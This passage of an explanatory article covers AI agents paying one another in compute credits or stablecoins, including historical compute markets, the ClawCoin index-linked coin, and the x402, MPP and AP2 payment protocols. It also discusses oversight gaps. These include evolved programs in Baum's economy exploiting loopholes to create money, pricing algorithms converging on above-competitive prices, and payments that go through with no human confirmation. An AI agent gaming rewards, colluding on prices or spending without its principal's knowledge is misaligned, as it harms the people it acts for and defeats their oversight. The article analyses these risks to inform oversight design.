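# AI agents that pay each other in compute credits, and how such payments can be overseen

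## What it means for AI agents to pay each other in compute

An AI agent is a program built on an AI model that plans and takes actions, such as buying a service, with little step-by-step human direction. Agents have begun to buy model calls, data and processor time from other software. Some researchers propose that when the seller is also an agent, the two should price and settle the transaction in units of computing ("compute") instead of dollars.

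Suppose a market analyst asks a research agent for a report on shipping costs. One of the agent's sources is a three-page port tariff in Portuguese. Another company's agent sells summaries of foreign-language documents and quotes a price of 0.4 cents. The research agent pays, sends the text and receives the summary a few seconds later. The analyst reads the finished report without learning of the purchase.

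Companies that sell the use of language models usually charge by the token, which is a short word or a piece of a longer one. Input tokens, which the model reads, usually cost less than output tokens, which it has to produce one after another. At rates of $1 per million input tokens and $4 per million output tokens, reading a 2,000-token tariff and writing a 500-token summary cost 0.2 cents each. Many recent models also write reasoning tokens to work through a problem before answering. These add to the cost, and Wu and Deng (2026) point out in *Computational Challenges in Token Economics* that commercial services may hide them from the customer.

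Programs send requests to a model through an API (application programming interface), and customers commonly pay for this access from a prepaid balance that each call reduces. Much of what providers sell as "API credits" is a balance in dollars that can be spent only with that provider. A compute credit in the strict sense entitles its holder to a stated amount of computing, such as ten million tokens of a named model or an hour on a named processor. Agents that have no account with each other can pay from a wallet, which is software that holds the keys to digital coins and signs transfers of them. The coin is usually a stablecoin, which is meant to keep a fixed value against a currency, in most cases one US dollar.

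Each agent has a principal, the person or organisation it acts for, and an operator, who runs the agent or its wallet. Here the principal is the analyst. The operator may be a software company the analyst has never dealt with, and may run thousands of agents at once. *An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) likens the instructions people give an AI system to an incomplete contract, because nobody can write down every case in advance. Training also leaves an agent's goals opaque, so "we cannot be sure what they are optimizing". In this example, the analyst asked for a report without specifying what a summary should cost or which suppliers were acceptable.

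### Compute as the good, the unit and the money

"Paying in compute" can mean three different things, and a purchase can involve any of them without the others.

An agent can buy compute, as the research agent does in the tariff purchase, whatever it pays with. The trade in compute is already large. *Token Economics for LLM Agents* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenRouter, a platform through which developers reach many companies' models, processed 0.4 trillion tokens a week in December 2024 and 27 trillion a week by March 2026. Those totals cover every kind of customer, so they measure demand for model use rather than trade between agents.

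Compute can also be the unit of account, the unit in which people or programs state prices, budgets and debts. The second agent would then quote its price as, for example, 4,000 standard tokens, and the analyst would give the research agent a budget of two million. Developers already set token budgets by capping how many tokens an agent can use per task, and researchers have studied how a model should reason under such a cap. But when one company's software sells to another's, the price list is normally in dollars.

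Compute can also be the medium of exchange, meaning the buyer pays with it. The research agent would transfer a credit for 4,000 tokens at some provider, and the second agent would spend it on model calls or pass it on to a supplier. Between independent agents, this is still mostly a proposal. Publicly observable payments settle almost entirely in dollar stablecoins.

Charging per token does not make the token a medium of exchange. Power companies charge per kilowatt-hour, but their customers pay in money. He and colleagues, whose survey names the kilowatt-hour as the token's industrial forerunner, nevertheless argue that because API providers everywhere charge per token, the token "has become the standard currency driving the AI economy". They treat it as a factor of production, a unit of account and a medium of exchange all at once. In a price of $4 per million tokens, however, the dollar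 is the unit of account and the token measures the quantity.

The tokens themselves could not circulate either. Once a model has written the summary, its 500 tokens are a piece of text that the recipient cannot spend. Agents could instead exchange compute credits, which are claims on tokens that a provider has yet to produce. The value of such a claim depends on whoever has promised to honour it. In a footnote, He and colleagues concede that tokens, unlike national currencies, differ from one another in usefulness. Wu and Deng add that the cost of producing a token depends on the hardware, the length of the text and what else the machine is processing at the time.

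### Markets in computer time before AI agents

Money that buys only computing has existed inside single institutions since the 1960s. Computer scientists call such internal money scrip. *An Equilibrium Analysis of Scrip Systems* (2012) traces its use in computing back to Harvard University's PDP-1, a machine that served one user at a time. Ivan Sutherland described the arrangement in 1968. Users bid for blocks of time in what *Spawn* (Waldspurger, Hogg and colleagues, 1992) calls a manual "futures market". Each user had an allowance, which was larger for more important projects. *Decentralized Markets versus Central Control* (Ygge and Akkermans, 2011) reports that people learned over time how to bid properly.

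The rules of the Stanford Artificial Intelligence Laboratory (1970) describe very restricted credits that were nearly compute credits in the modern sense. "Whams" bought only time at a display terminal, and "bams" bought only processor time. A half-time user had 4 whams and 100 bams, a full-time user had 8 and 200, and a "Panic User" with an emergency had 16 and 400. Anyone who reserved time and then used it got the credits back, so the allowance limited how much time a person could have on reserve, not how much computing they could do in a year.

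People did the buying in both laboratories, but in 1988 Miller and Drexler proposed leaving it to the software. *Markets and Computation* sketched a system in which the owners of storage and processor time charge every program that uses these resources. Each program passes its costs on to the programs it serves, and may add a royalty, until the bill reaches the human user at the end of the chain. If that user also owns the machines, the currency only circulates within the system, and its purpose is to show through prices which uses are worth their cost. The companion paper, *Incentive Engineering* (1988), supplied two of the mechanisms, an auction for processor time and a way of negotiating over storage that also frees memory no program needs any longer.

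Miller and Drexler observed that negotiating, keeping accounts and establishing trust all cost something, and that below a certain size of transaction even the simplest accounting costs more than it is worth. This limit applies directly to a purchase of 0.4 cents. They expected small programs to band together into "firms" with cheap internal rules for sharing income. They also noted that a legal system can only punish a breach after the fact, whereas a computer system can make some breaches impossible. For example, wallet software that enforces a spending cap can prevent an agent from exceeding it.

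Spawn, which Waldspurger and colleagues built at Xerox's Palo Alto Research Center, was a working version. It sold the idle time of networked workstations, and each sale went as follows:

1. A program on the idle machine opened an auction for the next slice of time, typically a minute in the experiments.
2. Tasks sent in sealed bids, each with a length of time, a sum of money and a short description of the job.
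3. Just before the current slice ended, the highest bidder won and paid the amount of the second-highest competing bid. With bids of 10, 7 and 4, the winner paid 7. With no rival it paid nothing.
4. A task already running could keep the machine if it paid the going price for another slice.

The second-price rule gives a bidder a reason to bid what the time is worth to it, because its bid determines whether it wins but not what it pays. Subtasks of the same application could declare each other "friendly" to avoid driving up the price for their common sponsor.

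System administrators negotiated how much money each user received, and some users could earn more by selling time on their own workstations. Each user's money funded a tree of tasks. Every manager task divided its income among its subtasks and could neither create nor destroy money, so the user at the top controlled the total however large the tree grew. The structure is the same when an AI agent hires other agents out of a fixed budget.

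In tests on up to nine machines, Spawn delivered about 90 per cent of the work that the same machines could have done running independently. Doubling the time slice to two minutes cut the overhead from 10.3 to 7.6 per cent. Competing applications got processor time roughly in proportion to their funding. Its weakness was security, because Waldspurger and colleagues did not try to stop malicious users from forging currency or cheating other agents. Companies that know nothing of each other would need such protection, though colleagues on one research network could do without it.

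Few of these markets lasted. In *Why Markets Could (But Don't Currently) Solve Resource Allocation Problems in Systems*, Shneidman, Ng and colleagues say the 1960s work was short-lived because the shared machines mostly had one owner and cooperative users, and pricing was more trouble than it was worth. They mainly blame the failure of later systems on virtual currency, which almost all of them used. Heavy users ran out of it, other users hoarded it or left with it, and every newcomer's starting balance added to inflation. Above all, holders could hardly convert it into anything else. A person might sell computing time for euros, they wrote, but not for "un-exchangable Woozies". They suggested trying real money.

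*Quota Marketplace* (2026), a paper on pricing the computing that machine-learning teams use for training, repeats the complaint about exchange and adds that whoever designs such a currency must also control inflation and price swings. Agents today mostly pay in something tied to the dollar, which is unsurprising given that record.

### The sandbox economy

Shneidman and colleagues wanted people to contribute machines, so they saw it as a defect if nobody could take a currency out of the system. People worried about what agents might do with money may see this restriction as a safety feature. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, mostly at Google DeepMind, see it that way in *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025). They use the term "sandbox economy" for a set of linked digital markets in which AI agents transact with one another, and they describe such an economy along two dimensions.

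One dimension is origin. An economy is intentional if somebody designed it for a purpose, such as safe experimentation, and emergent if it arose as a by-product of many people adopting agents. The other dimension is permeability, or how far events and value in either the agents' economy or the human economy can pass into the other. Any combination is possible. Spawn was intentional and nearly impermeable. Miller and Drexler wanted an intentional market continuous with human commerce. An emergent economy could be fairly impermeable if people and agents found it awkward to trade with each other.

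Tomašev and colleagues describe the agent economy now developing as emergent and highly permeable. They assume this rather than measure it, but payment in dollar stablecoins fits the description well, since an operator can usually convert its agent's stablecoin earnings into dollars. They note that, at the extreme, a permeable sandbox is just AI agents taking part in the ordinary economy. They worry about contagion, citing the 2010 "flash crash", which many attribute to trading programs that reacted to one another faster than people could step in. They argue that a similar failure among agents could spread to the wider economy if nothing separates the two.

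They discuss a special currency for agents as one remedy. Holders might exchange it for ordinary money, a set budget of computing or a budget of actions in the outside world, with some human oversight of the exchange. They also suggest giving every user's agent the same starting amount to bid with for shared resources such as processor time, whereas Sutherland's scheme gave more to important projects. They admit that a more capable agent might still bid better with the same amount.

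An agents' economy completely sealed off from the human one would be useless, so some connection between them has to remain. How closely they are connected depends on the choices of everyone who connects an agent to a market, not on any single company or government. Reducing that connection therefore takes coordination among parties who each gain from staying connected.

### What an overseer has to find out

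Tomašev and colleagues expect that humans will often be unable to oversee agents in real time, because agents can make thousands of decisions in an instant. In those cases, people can only set rules beforehand and check records afterwards. Someone checking the record of the 0.4-cent summary would need to answer four questions.

The research agent received 500 tokens of text, but it cannot verify from the text alone that the compute was delivered. It cannot tell whether the promised model or a cheaper one wrote the text, or how many hidden reasoning tokens went into it.

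If a port fee in the summary is wrong, the party responsible may be the research agent's operator, the company behind the second agent, or another supplier to which the second agent passed the job without saying so. The analyst, who is the principal, did not know about any of them.

Sellers who all quote 0.4 cents are not necessarily competing on price. They may quote it because the work costs that much, or because their pricing programs have each learned not to undercut the others. Hadfield and Koh cite laboratory experiments and evidence from a real market in which independent pricing algorithms arrived at prices above the competitive level.

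The second agent's wallet now holds 0.4 cents in stablecoins. Its operator can cash them in, or the agent can spend them on more computing or send them to another wallet that the same operator controls. If the agent had been paid in compute credits instead, it could spend them only on computing, unless someone offered dollars for them.

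## What a compute credit is worth and who can issue it

Software that can weigh thousands of offers a second might not need money. People need money partly because barter depends on a coincidence of wants. An apple farmer who wants a chicken must find someone who has a chicken to spare and wants apples. Imas and Krishnan ran an experiment, described on Imas's blog, to see whether agents built on language models could overcome this problem by negotiating.

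Each agent started with one good, wanted another, and could take one action per round. Barter worked in very small groups, but with 8 to 12 agents the success rate fell below 50 per cent. A central planner helped slightly. Letting agents issue IOUs produced a few more trades, but no IOU began to circulate as money, even though the models' replies in conversation described this as the smart thing to do. When agents had money and an exchange where they could post bids and offers, every agent got what it wanted, and the work grew only in proportion to the number of agents.

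The agents traded toy goods, and the exchange never failed. In one run with eight agents, it handled 23 incoming and 23 outgoing messages while prices stayed fixed. The result supports giving agents a common unit and a place to trade, but it gives no reason to prefer compute over dollars as the unit.

Money has emerged among programs simpler than AI agents. In *Money as a Medium of Exchange in an Economy with Artificially Intelligent Agents*, Marimon, McGrattan and Sargent (1990) simulated eight economies of programs that learned which goods to accept. In one of them, an object with no use of its own became money. They borrowed a model in which trade can occur only if somebody accepts a good in order to pass it on, as QuantEcon's *Money as a Medium of Exchange among Artificially Intelligent Agents* explains. *Agent-based modeling and the sociology of money* (2025) criticises models of this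 family for treating money only as a medium of exchange and neglecting the institutions behind it. For a compute credit, those institutions include whoever issues it and whoever has promised to honour it.

Agents also respond to whether a credit buys something they need. *AI Agent Economics* (Zhang and Shang, 2026) put groups of six agents in simulated worlds where each model call used 0.08 units of "energy" and each day used another 3. An agent that ran out was eliminated. Agents could earn new energy only by completing cybersecurity tasks, and an automatic checker had to confirm each solution first. In four of the worlds, agents could still see and transfer their balances, but running out had no consequences. Agents made only 1 transfer in those worlds, compared with 41 in the matched worlds. The sample is small, but the drop is large, and it fits the old complaint about virtual currencies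 that buy nothing anyone needs.

### Four candidate units

A vendor's prepaid credits are the most direct claim on computing, but agents can rarely pay each other with them. *ClawCoin* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that an agent cannot transfer part of its quota to a supplier. A supplier that uses another vendor's models would have no use for it anyway.

A GPU-hour is an hour's use of one graphics processor, the type of chip that runs most AI models. Financial firms have started to treat it as a commodity. CME Group (2026), which runs derivatives exchanges, announced futures contracts on the rental prices of two Nvidia processors, the H100 and the newer B200. Each contract covers 730 GPU-hours, or one processor for a month (CME Group, *Initial Listing of Two (2) Compute Futures Contracts*, 2026). The launch was due on 5 October 2026, but Campbell reported that regulatory approval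 would not come in time (*Wall Street's GPU Futures Push Stalls at the CFTC*). By late October, the US derivatives regulator had received more than 100 responses to its request for input (Srinivasan, *CFTC weighs approach to compute derivatives as AI economy expands*, 2026).

Even a standard GPU-hour, unlike a barrel of oil, cannot be stored. Yang (2026), in a Chinese-language report on the planned contracts, notes that an hour in which the processor sits idle is lost. A credit for future GPU-hours is therefore a promise that a machine will be free later, with no stored supply behind it. *AI Token Futures Market* (2026) proposes futures on model tokens instead, but they have the same storage problem.

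Any agent with a wallet can accept dollar stablecoins, but the amount of computing they buy changes with vendors' prices. Agents can transfer an index-linked coin in the same way, and its dollar value is meant to follow the price of computing so that it buys about the same amount over time.

| Unit | What the holder can claim | Can agents pay each other with it? | If computing prices halve |
|---|---|---|---|
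| Vendor credit for a stated number of tokens | Tokens from one provider | Rarely | It buys the same number of tokens |
| GPU-hour | Time on a named type of processor | Only if the machine's owner honours a transferred claim | It buys the same hour |
| Dollar stablecoin | One dollar from the issuer | Yes | It buys twice as much |
| Index-linked coin | Dollars in proportion to a price index | Yes | It buys the same amount but redeems for half the dollars |

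Suppose the market analyst from the earlier example gives the research agent $100, and a typical model call costs 0.4 cents. The $100 covers 25,000 calls. If the price halves, it covers 50,000, and if the price doubles, it covers 12,500. If the analyst instead sets a compute budget of 25,000 calls, the number of calls stays the same, but they cost $50 if the price halves and $200 if it doubles.

Neither budget is safer in every respect. The dollar budget limits how much the analyst can lose. But if the analyst's employer set it to limit how much the agent does, a price cut has doubled that limit without anyone deciding to raise it.

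### How ClawCoin would work

ClawCoin, which Li and colleagues proposed in April 2026, is the most detailed design for an index-linked coin of this kind. They start from an agent's treasury:

T(t+1) = T(t) + R(t) − K(t)

In the equation, T is what the agent holds at time t, R is what it earns in that period, and K is what it spends on operating. The equation is the same in any currency. ClawCoin aims to keep the agent's execution capacity steady, meaning the amount of standard computing that its treasury can pay for. In dollars, that capacity is the treasury divided by the current price of computing, so it shrinks when the price rises, even if the balance stays the same. To keep it steady, ClawCoin uses a price basket, a signed price feed, a reserve vault and a way of settling a whole chain of payments at once.

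The price basket consists of standard jobs, each with a fixed number of input and output tokens. For every model in the basket, the software works out what each vendor would charge for these jobs. If three vendors of the same model would charge 0.40, 0.42 and 0.90 cents, the index takes the median, 0.42 cents, so the expensive vendor has no more influence than if it had charged 0.43. The software then adds up the models' weighted medians, blends the result with the previous value, and caps how far the published index can move in one period.

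A program on a blockchain cannot access vendors' price lists, so an oracle, a service that supplies outside data, has to publish the index on the blockchain. The oracle's operators sign each value together with the time, the version of the basket and a cryptographic fingerprint of the prices they used. In one design, a set number of committee members must sign. In another, independent reporters each submit a value and the system uses the median. The program rejects any value that comes from an unauthorised source, is out of date or moves the index further than the cap allows. The program can check who signed a value, but not whether the prices behind it are real.

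The reserve vault holds dollar stablecoins and issues ClawCoins in exchange for them. Each coin's value in dollars is the current index divided by the starting index. Someone who deposits $100 at the start receives 100 coins. If the index rises by a quarter, those coins redeem for $125, and if it instead halves, they redeem for $50. Anyone can create new coins, but only by depositing their full current value.

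The vault must also hold more than it owes, because its coverage ratio (reserves divided by the current value of all coins) has to stay above a minimum greater than 1. A deposit of $100 creates $100 worth of coins, so deposits alone can't provide this margin. Li and colleagues accept that a real deployment would need large surplus reserves, a sponsor's money as a buffer, or reserves that earn a return.

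A ClawCoin entitles its holder to dollars, and no model provider has promised to accept it, so it is not a compute credit as defined here. An agent whose vendor charges in dollars must convert its coins back into stablecoins before it can buy model calls.

A single transaction settles the whole delegation chain, the sequence of agents through which a task and its budget pass. If the research agent owes a translator, a fact-checker and an editor, the transaction pays all three or none. The agent that starts the job can lock a maximum budget in escrow, and the program refuses any payment that would exceed it. All-or-nothing payment protects the buyer from paying for half a job, but if the editor fails, the translator may go unpaid for work on which it has already used tokens.

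The design is meant to withstand an attacker who may control a minority of the vendors' price feeds and a minority of the oracle's operators. The attacker may also trade just ahead of a price update, propose harmful rule changes, or use many accounts to rush the vault. The design offers no protection if most vendors collude, if governments shut down the custodians who hold the reserves, or if the underlying blockchain fails.

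### What the simulator and the testbed measured

Li and colleagues compared ClawCoin with plain dollar stablecoins, and with stablecoins plus a price index that each agent keeps privately. They also tried quotes that followed each provider's current prices, but these did worse than plain stablecoins on most measures. Some tests ran in a market simulator, and others on a testbed with six agent roles, including a planner, a coder and a verifier, which all used the same language model on the same server.

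| Measure | Dollars | Dollars with private indices | ClawCoin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulator: largest fall in what a treasury could buy | 24.7% | 6.8% | 1.9% |
| Simulator: spread between agents' quotes for the same job | 0.141 | 0.093 | 0.041 |
| Simulator: jobs that ended with only some suppliers paid | 6.4% | 5.9% | 0% |
| Simulator: jobs that failed in chains of eight steps | 17.6% | 10.8% | 3.2% |
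| Testbed: jobs completed successfully | 81.5% | 84.8% | 92.7% |
| Testbed: agents still solvent after 500 rounds | 4 of 8 | 5 of 8 | 6 of 8 |

Several of these results follow from the rules. A coin that tracks the price of computing will buy a steady amount of it, and all-or-nothing payment rules out partial payment. The tests are useful because they confirm that software with this many parts does what its designers intended.

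The gain in completed jobs is harder to interpret. It must come from the payment arrangements, because the agents and the model were the same throughout. But the ClawCoin runs changed three of these arrangements together: the unit, the all-or-nothing payment and the locked budget. A program on a blockchain could apply the last two to ordinary stablecoins, but nobody tested that combination. The difference in solvency is due to two agents.

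The simulator used synthetic prices, and the coin ran on a local test network. Such experiments cannot show whether real vendors would try to influence the index, whether anyone would fund the reserve, or whether independent operators would accept the coin.

### The case against a compute-indexed coin

One objection is that computing may get cheaper. Wu and Deng survey techniques that cut the cost of producing a token, such as having a small model draft text that a larger one only checks. If providers pass such savings on to customers, ClawCoins will be worth fewer dollars. An agent whose only costs are model calls may be no worse off, since its costs fall too, but an operator who also pays salaries will be, because salaries don't fall with the price of computing.

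The published tests hardly address this. In the simulator, a fixed dollar treasury could buy 918 units of computing on average, against a reference level of 1,000. Prices must therefore have been above the reference level on average, so the tests ran under the conditions that suit the coin best.

Models also differ in quality. *Token Arena* (2026), a benchmark of AI services, compares them by dollars per correct answer: the price per token, times the number of tokens used, divided by the share of answers that are right. Suppose one model costs $2 per million tokens, uses 3,000 tokens per question and is right 60 per cent of the time, so each correct answer costs 1 cent. Another model costs twice as much per token, at $4 per million, but it uses only 1,200 tokens per question and is right 96 per cent of the time, so each correct answer costs half a cent.

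Li and colleagues deliberately left quality out of the index because including it would require a constantly updated measure of usefulness, and they expected disputes over which benchmark to use. They acknowledge that two agents quoting the same price in ClawCoins may deliver very different work. A buyer would still need to rely on reputation or a contract to tell them apart.

The index also depends on prices that vendors set themselves. When one of five vendors reported prices that were 50 per cent too high, a simple average rose by 11.8 per cent and the median by only 1.9 per cent. But the median helps only where several independent vendors sell the same model. If the developer is the only seller, there are no other prices to offset an inflated one, and the rules exclude any model with too few vendors. The index would therefore give more weight to openly available models that many companies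 host, and could become a poor measure of costs for agents that use proprietary ones. Li and colleagues acknowledge that a vendor could shift the index slowly through many small price changes, and that list prices miss private discounts.

The most serious financial risk is a run on the reserve. The vault's assets are in dollars, but its debts grow with the price of computing. If the compute price index rises by 1 per cent every period and nobody adds money, a vault that starts with $150,000 in reserves and coins worth $100,000 will fall below a minimum coverage ratio of 1.1 in the 32nd period.

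The cap on the index slows this process but creates another weakness. If vendors doubled their prices overnight, an index that can rise by at most 1 per cent per period would take about 70 periods to catch up. Anyone who read the price lists could deposit dollars, wait for the index to rise, and redeem the coins at a profit taken from the reserve. Limits on how many coins the vault issues and redeems per period keep these gains small, and Li and colleagues regard the remaining gains as unavoidable.

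They also simulated a rush of redemptions under three conditions. After a mild price rise, the vault honoured every request within five periods. After a sharper one it honoured 92 per cent. When prices kept rising and little new money came in, it honoured 61 per cent and then suspended operations. No holder was forced to take a loss, but an agent that is waiting in the queue may be unable to pay for its next model call. (An overseer might welcome the same delay, as time in which to step in.)

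A single agent can get most of the benefit by keeping dollars and tracking computing prices privately, as the first row of the results shows. Li and colleagues give three reasons why this fails between strangers. Agents with different private indices cannot compare quotes without a trusted intermediary, a program on a blockchain cannot enforce a budget in a unit it has no access to, and outsiders cannot audit an unpublished index.

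These are good reasons for a public index, but they do not show that a coin is needed. The program that holds a job's budget could use the published index to express its spending limit in units of computing, then pay suppliers in stablecoins. Compute would then be the unit of account and the dollar would be the medium of exchange, with no new reserve that could face a run. Li and colleagues claim only that a coin is the minimal way to get all the properties they want when there is no trusted common operator. Their experiments do not test the simpler alternative of combining an index with stablecoin payments.

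### Why it matters who can create credits

An ordinary payment lowers the payer's balance and raises the recipient's by the same amount. *Econophysics, Statistical Mechanics Approach to* (2007) compares this to the conservation of energy and calls it the key to how money functions. If participants could create their own money, they could buy everything for nothing.

Eric Baum saw what happens when this rule fails in an economy of learning programs. Baum, in *Toward a Model of Mind as a Laissez-Faire Economy of Idiots* (1996), described an early version, which he called Hayek after the economist. Baum and Durdanovic (2000), in *Evolution of Cooperative Problem Solving in an Artificial Economy*, report on later ones. The programs had to rearrange stacks of coloured blocks to match a pattern, as follows:

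1. Each program bids for the right to make the next moves.
2. The highest bidder pays its bid to the previous winner and makes its moves.
3. It collects any reward for solving the puzzle, as well as the bid of whichever program wins next.
4. Programs that make enough money produce mutated copies of themselves, and those that lose their starting capital disappear.

A program that only prepares a position for other programs can make a profit under these rules, because the next program will pay more to take over a promising position. These payments pass the final reward back along the chain of programs. The system learned to solve almost all puzzles with stacks 200 blocks high.

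Baum and Durdanovic then deliberately broke the rules. The population evolved to exploit any way to create money without solving puzzles. When money leaked out too quickly, the economy collapsed into more or less random programs. They also weakened property rights by choosing each winner in a lottery weighted by the bids. The program in control could then no longer stay there by outbidding the rest, and these runs never solved a puzzle of more than six blocks. *Compuchemical Economies* (Somers, 2010) quotes Baum's later explanation that an evolutionary program "will always discover any loophole to earn money more simply". Programs that happened to collect easy money multiplied, so none of this required an intention to cheat.

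Qi, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Economy of Minds*, rebuilt this economy with language-model agents, keeping the rule that each winner pays the one before it. On a set of mathematics problems, the best run raised the group's accuracy from 15.9 to 57.0 per cent, but the average run reached only 43.9 per cent. A single agent without the group's restrictions scored 51.9 per cent. Raising or lowering the rewards, or raising the rent that agents paid to stay in the population, reduced the group's average to between 39.0 and 41.8 per cent. The flow of money in and out therefore affected these agents too, but far less than in Baum's broken economies.

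Rules about issuing credits help an overseer only if the software follows them. Lei and Lei (2026), in *Mechanism-Implementation Divergence in a Deployed LLM Agent Economy*, studied AITRAP, a platform where 22 agents earn credits by adding steps to shared chains of reasoning. These credits are reward points and don't entitle the holder to computing, but the platform issues them as any vendor might. It announced a tenfold reward, worth 200 credits, for contributions that other agents built on. The code paid a bonus of 180, and only under four conditions. The bonus was also delayed until another agent had continued the work and a third had continued that continuation, which no agent could have learned from the announcement. Of 354 candidate contributions, the 301 that lacked this second continuation received no bonus. Of the 53 that had it, 36 received the bonus, and it remains unexplained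 why the other 17 did not.

The gap between the platform's published rules and its actual rewards later widened. From 28 November 2026, observers found the platform recording a base reward of 100 credits for every type of contribution, while its public rules still listed amounts from 5 to 40. Anyone relying on those rules would have misjudged how many credits the platform was creating. The paper's first author, Lei Zhenbing, created the platform, which is a conflict of interest but also explains the unusually full access to its records.

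An overseer can check a vault like ClawCoin's more easily than a vendor's credits, because the number of coins and the size of the reserve are both public. Outsiders do not know how many credits a vendor has sold, or how much computing it will have available to honour them, unless the vendor discloses this. If its terms allow, a vendor can also devalue its credits without issuing more, by charging more credits per call.

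### Budgets in several units at once

Limiting what agents spend may not require a new currency. Gebauer (2026), in *Internet Agent Communication Protocol*, proposes that every request from one agent to another carry a "Budget-Limit" header, a line of data that sets the most the task may use. The draft's example allows 5,000 tokens, 120 seconds of computing time and 10 US dollars. When model prices change, the token limit stays the same, but the dollar limit buys more or fewer tokens. If prices rise enough, a task will reach the dollar limit before the token limit.

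Before buying, an agent can ask for a quote in the same units. The seller's server checks that the buyer has enough budget and permission to make purchases, and afterwards returns a signed receipt with the quantity and price. One error code indicates that the budget is too small for the request, and another that a task went over its budget. The person or organisation an agent acts for can top up its budget.

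The proposal is an Internet-Draft, a working document that anyone can submit to the body that develops internet standards, and it expires in January 2027. Its limit of 5,000 tokens does not specify a model, so an agent could stay within it and still use a much more powerful model than its principal intended. Each agent's own software also records the remaining budget. The draft recommends, but does not require, synchronising that record with a shared network, so an overseer would have to trust the operator's software to count correctly.

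## How one agent pays another, and where the human decision drops out

An agent with a budget still needs a way to pay. Online checkouts assume a buyer who can open an account, type in card details and press a button to confirm. Several companies have published payment protocols for software buyers, and in most of them a payment can go through without a person filling in a form or confirming the purchase.

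The most widely used protocol for these payments is x402, according to Hodge (2026) in *Who's Actually Paying?*, an analysis for the blockchain-tracing company TRM Labs. When a program requests something from a web server, the server replies with a numbered status code, such as 404 for a page that does not exist. The web's designers reserved code 402, "Payment Required", but it never came into common use. Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange, later built x402 around it. The Agentic AI Foundation's *402 Payment Required* dates the protocol's second version to December 2025. OpenZeppelin (2026), a blockchain security company, reports that the Linux Foundation now governs the protocol.

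### An x402 payment, step by step

Coinbase's *How x402 Works* divides a payment into eleven steps. For the 0.4-cent summary in the earlier example, they reduce to seven:

1. The research agent sends the seller's server an ordinary web request for the summary.
2. The server replies with "402 Payment Required" and a quote. Fireblocks, which sells wallet software, lists its contents as the amount, the coin, the blockchain and the address to pay.
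3. The agent's wallet signs a one-time authorisation for exactly that amount, and the agent repeats its request with the authorisation attached.
4. The server forwards the authorisation to a facilitator, a service that checks whether the payment meets the seller's terms and the network's requirements.
5. If the payment is valid, the second agent writes the summary. If not, the server sends another 402 reply.
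6. The facilitator submits the transfer to the blockchain, pays the network fee and waits for confirmation.
7. The server sends the research agent the summary, along with details of the settlement.

In this sequence, the seller starts work before any money moves, and the money moves before the buyer sees the result. A server can also do the facilitator's job itself, though Coinbase recommends using a facilitator to check payments.

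Coinbase also lets a seller ask for authorisation up to a maximum and then charge only for what the buyer used. This suits model calls, because nobody knows beforehand how many tokens an answer will take. But the agent signs before the final price is set, and has to rely on the seller's count of what it used.

Each party learns only part of what happened. The seller learns which wallet address paid. According to Cloudflare's *x402*, the customer needs no account, session or API key. The facilitator receives the payment and the terms that the payment has to meet. The blockchain keeps a public record of the two addresses, the amount and the time, but not of the tariff, the summary or the reason for the purchase. Hodge points out that an ordinary script making the same purchase would leave an identical record. People can declare in public registries that an agent's address belongs to them, but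 most don't, and nobody has verified the declarations of those who do. The analyst learns of the purchase only if the agent's operator keeps a log and shares it.

### Why cards cannot handle a 0.4-cent purchase

Part of the fee for a card payment is fixed, however small the purchase. OpenZeppelin, citing a report by the trading firm Keyrock, puts the minimum card fee at $0.30, which is 75 times the price of the summary. Stripe, which processes payments for online businesses, lists a minimum payment of $0.50 in *MPP* for agents paying by card. Its minimum for stablecoins is one cent, which is still more than the summary costs.

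Blockchains charge for transfers too, so developers have found ways to combine many small payments into one. Circle, which issues the stablecoin USDC, collects signed authorisations and settles the net amounts in bulk, paying the network fee once per batch. The Machine Payments Protocol (MPP), which Stripe developed with the payments company Tempo, offers "sessions", in which the buyer deposits money at the start and sends a signed voucher with each request. The seller's server periodically cashes in the vouchers. MPP's *Frequently asked questions* says sessions allow payments as small as $0.0001.

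The same page lists sessions as an advantage over x402, on the grounds that x402 needs a blockchain transaction for every request. That comparison comes from a rival and is at best incomplete, because Circle's batches work within x402 and Coinbase's documentation describes deferred settlement.

Combining payments makes tiny purchases affordable but gives an overseer less to examine. MPP's *Stripe* explains that Stripe records session settlements of at least one cent. If the research agent bought 1,000 summaries in a session and the seller settled once, the record would show a single payment of $4. To find out what the money bought, an overseer would need the buyer's or the seller's files.

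### Where a person approves, and what the approval covers

x402 does not require a person to approve a payment. The agent signs the payment and the facilitator broadcasts it, and Hodge observes that a confirmation step, a hold or a review queue would have "nowhere to sit" between the two. The last human decision may be when the operator funds the wallet.

MPP uses nearly the same exchange of messages, but it also works with cards and other payment methods. *The "Payment" HTTP Authentication Scheme* (Ryan, Moxey and colleagues, 2026) sets out its core rules. Before authorising a payment, the buyer's software must check that the amount is reasonable, the recipient and currency are as expected, and the payment's validity period is appropriate. It must not rely on the seller's description of the purchase, because a dishonest seller could describe one amount and request another.

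Ryan and colleagues also recommend that buyers' software, particularly wallets in web browsers, ask the user to confirm before paying and never respond to payment requests automatically. Yet MPP's website advertises agents that pay for each request without "human intervention". Confirmation is only a recommendation, so developers can remove the human decision altogether without breaking the rules. The four checks remain mandatory, but each developer decides what counts as a reasonable amount. Companies already use MPP for real payments, although the rules are still an Internet-Draft, last updated on 9 September 2026 and due to expire on 13 March 2027.

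Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) addresses the separate problem of proving that a user authorised a purchase. OpenZeppelin reports that Google donated it in April 2026 to the FIDO Alliance, an industry body best known for login standards. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* defines two kinds of signed permission, called mandates. A checkout mandate covers what the agent buys, and a payment mandate covers how it pays.

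If the user is present, they see the final basket and sign for exactly that. If not, they sign "open" mandates beforehand, with limits such as a budget and a list of allowed payment methods. The user can then leave, and the agent puts together a basket and signs "closed" mandates for it with its own key. The merchant and the provider of the payment credentials check that the purchase fits the user's limits, and they must do so with deterministic code, not a language model. The screen where the user signs must not depend on a language model either. AP2 treats any agent in the exchange as a potential attacker.

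Of these protocols, AP2 produces the best evidence of a human decision, but the evidence has gaps. The shopping agent uses its own understanding of the task to draft the limits that the user signs. A trusted agent provider can sign in place of the user. Version 0.2 has no rules for passing on the mandate when the research agent hires another agent that also has to buy something. An agent is also not allowed to use one open mandate to approve several different baskets, so AP2 suits buying a pair of shoes better than buying hundreds of summaries.

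Mastercard designed Agent Pay for Machines, which it launched on 10 June 2026, for large numbers of small purchases. Mastercard's *Agent Pay for Machines* gives the example of a coffee shop whose agent builds it a website:

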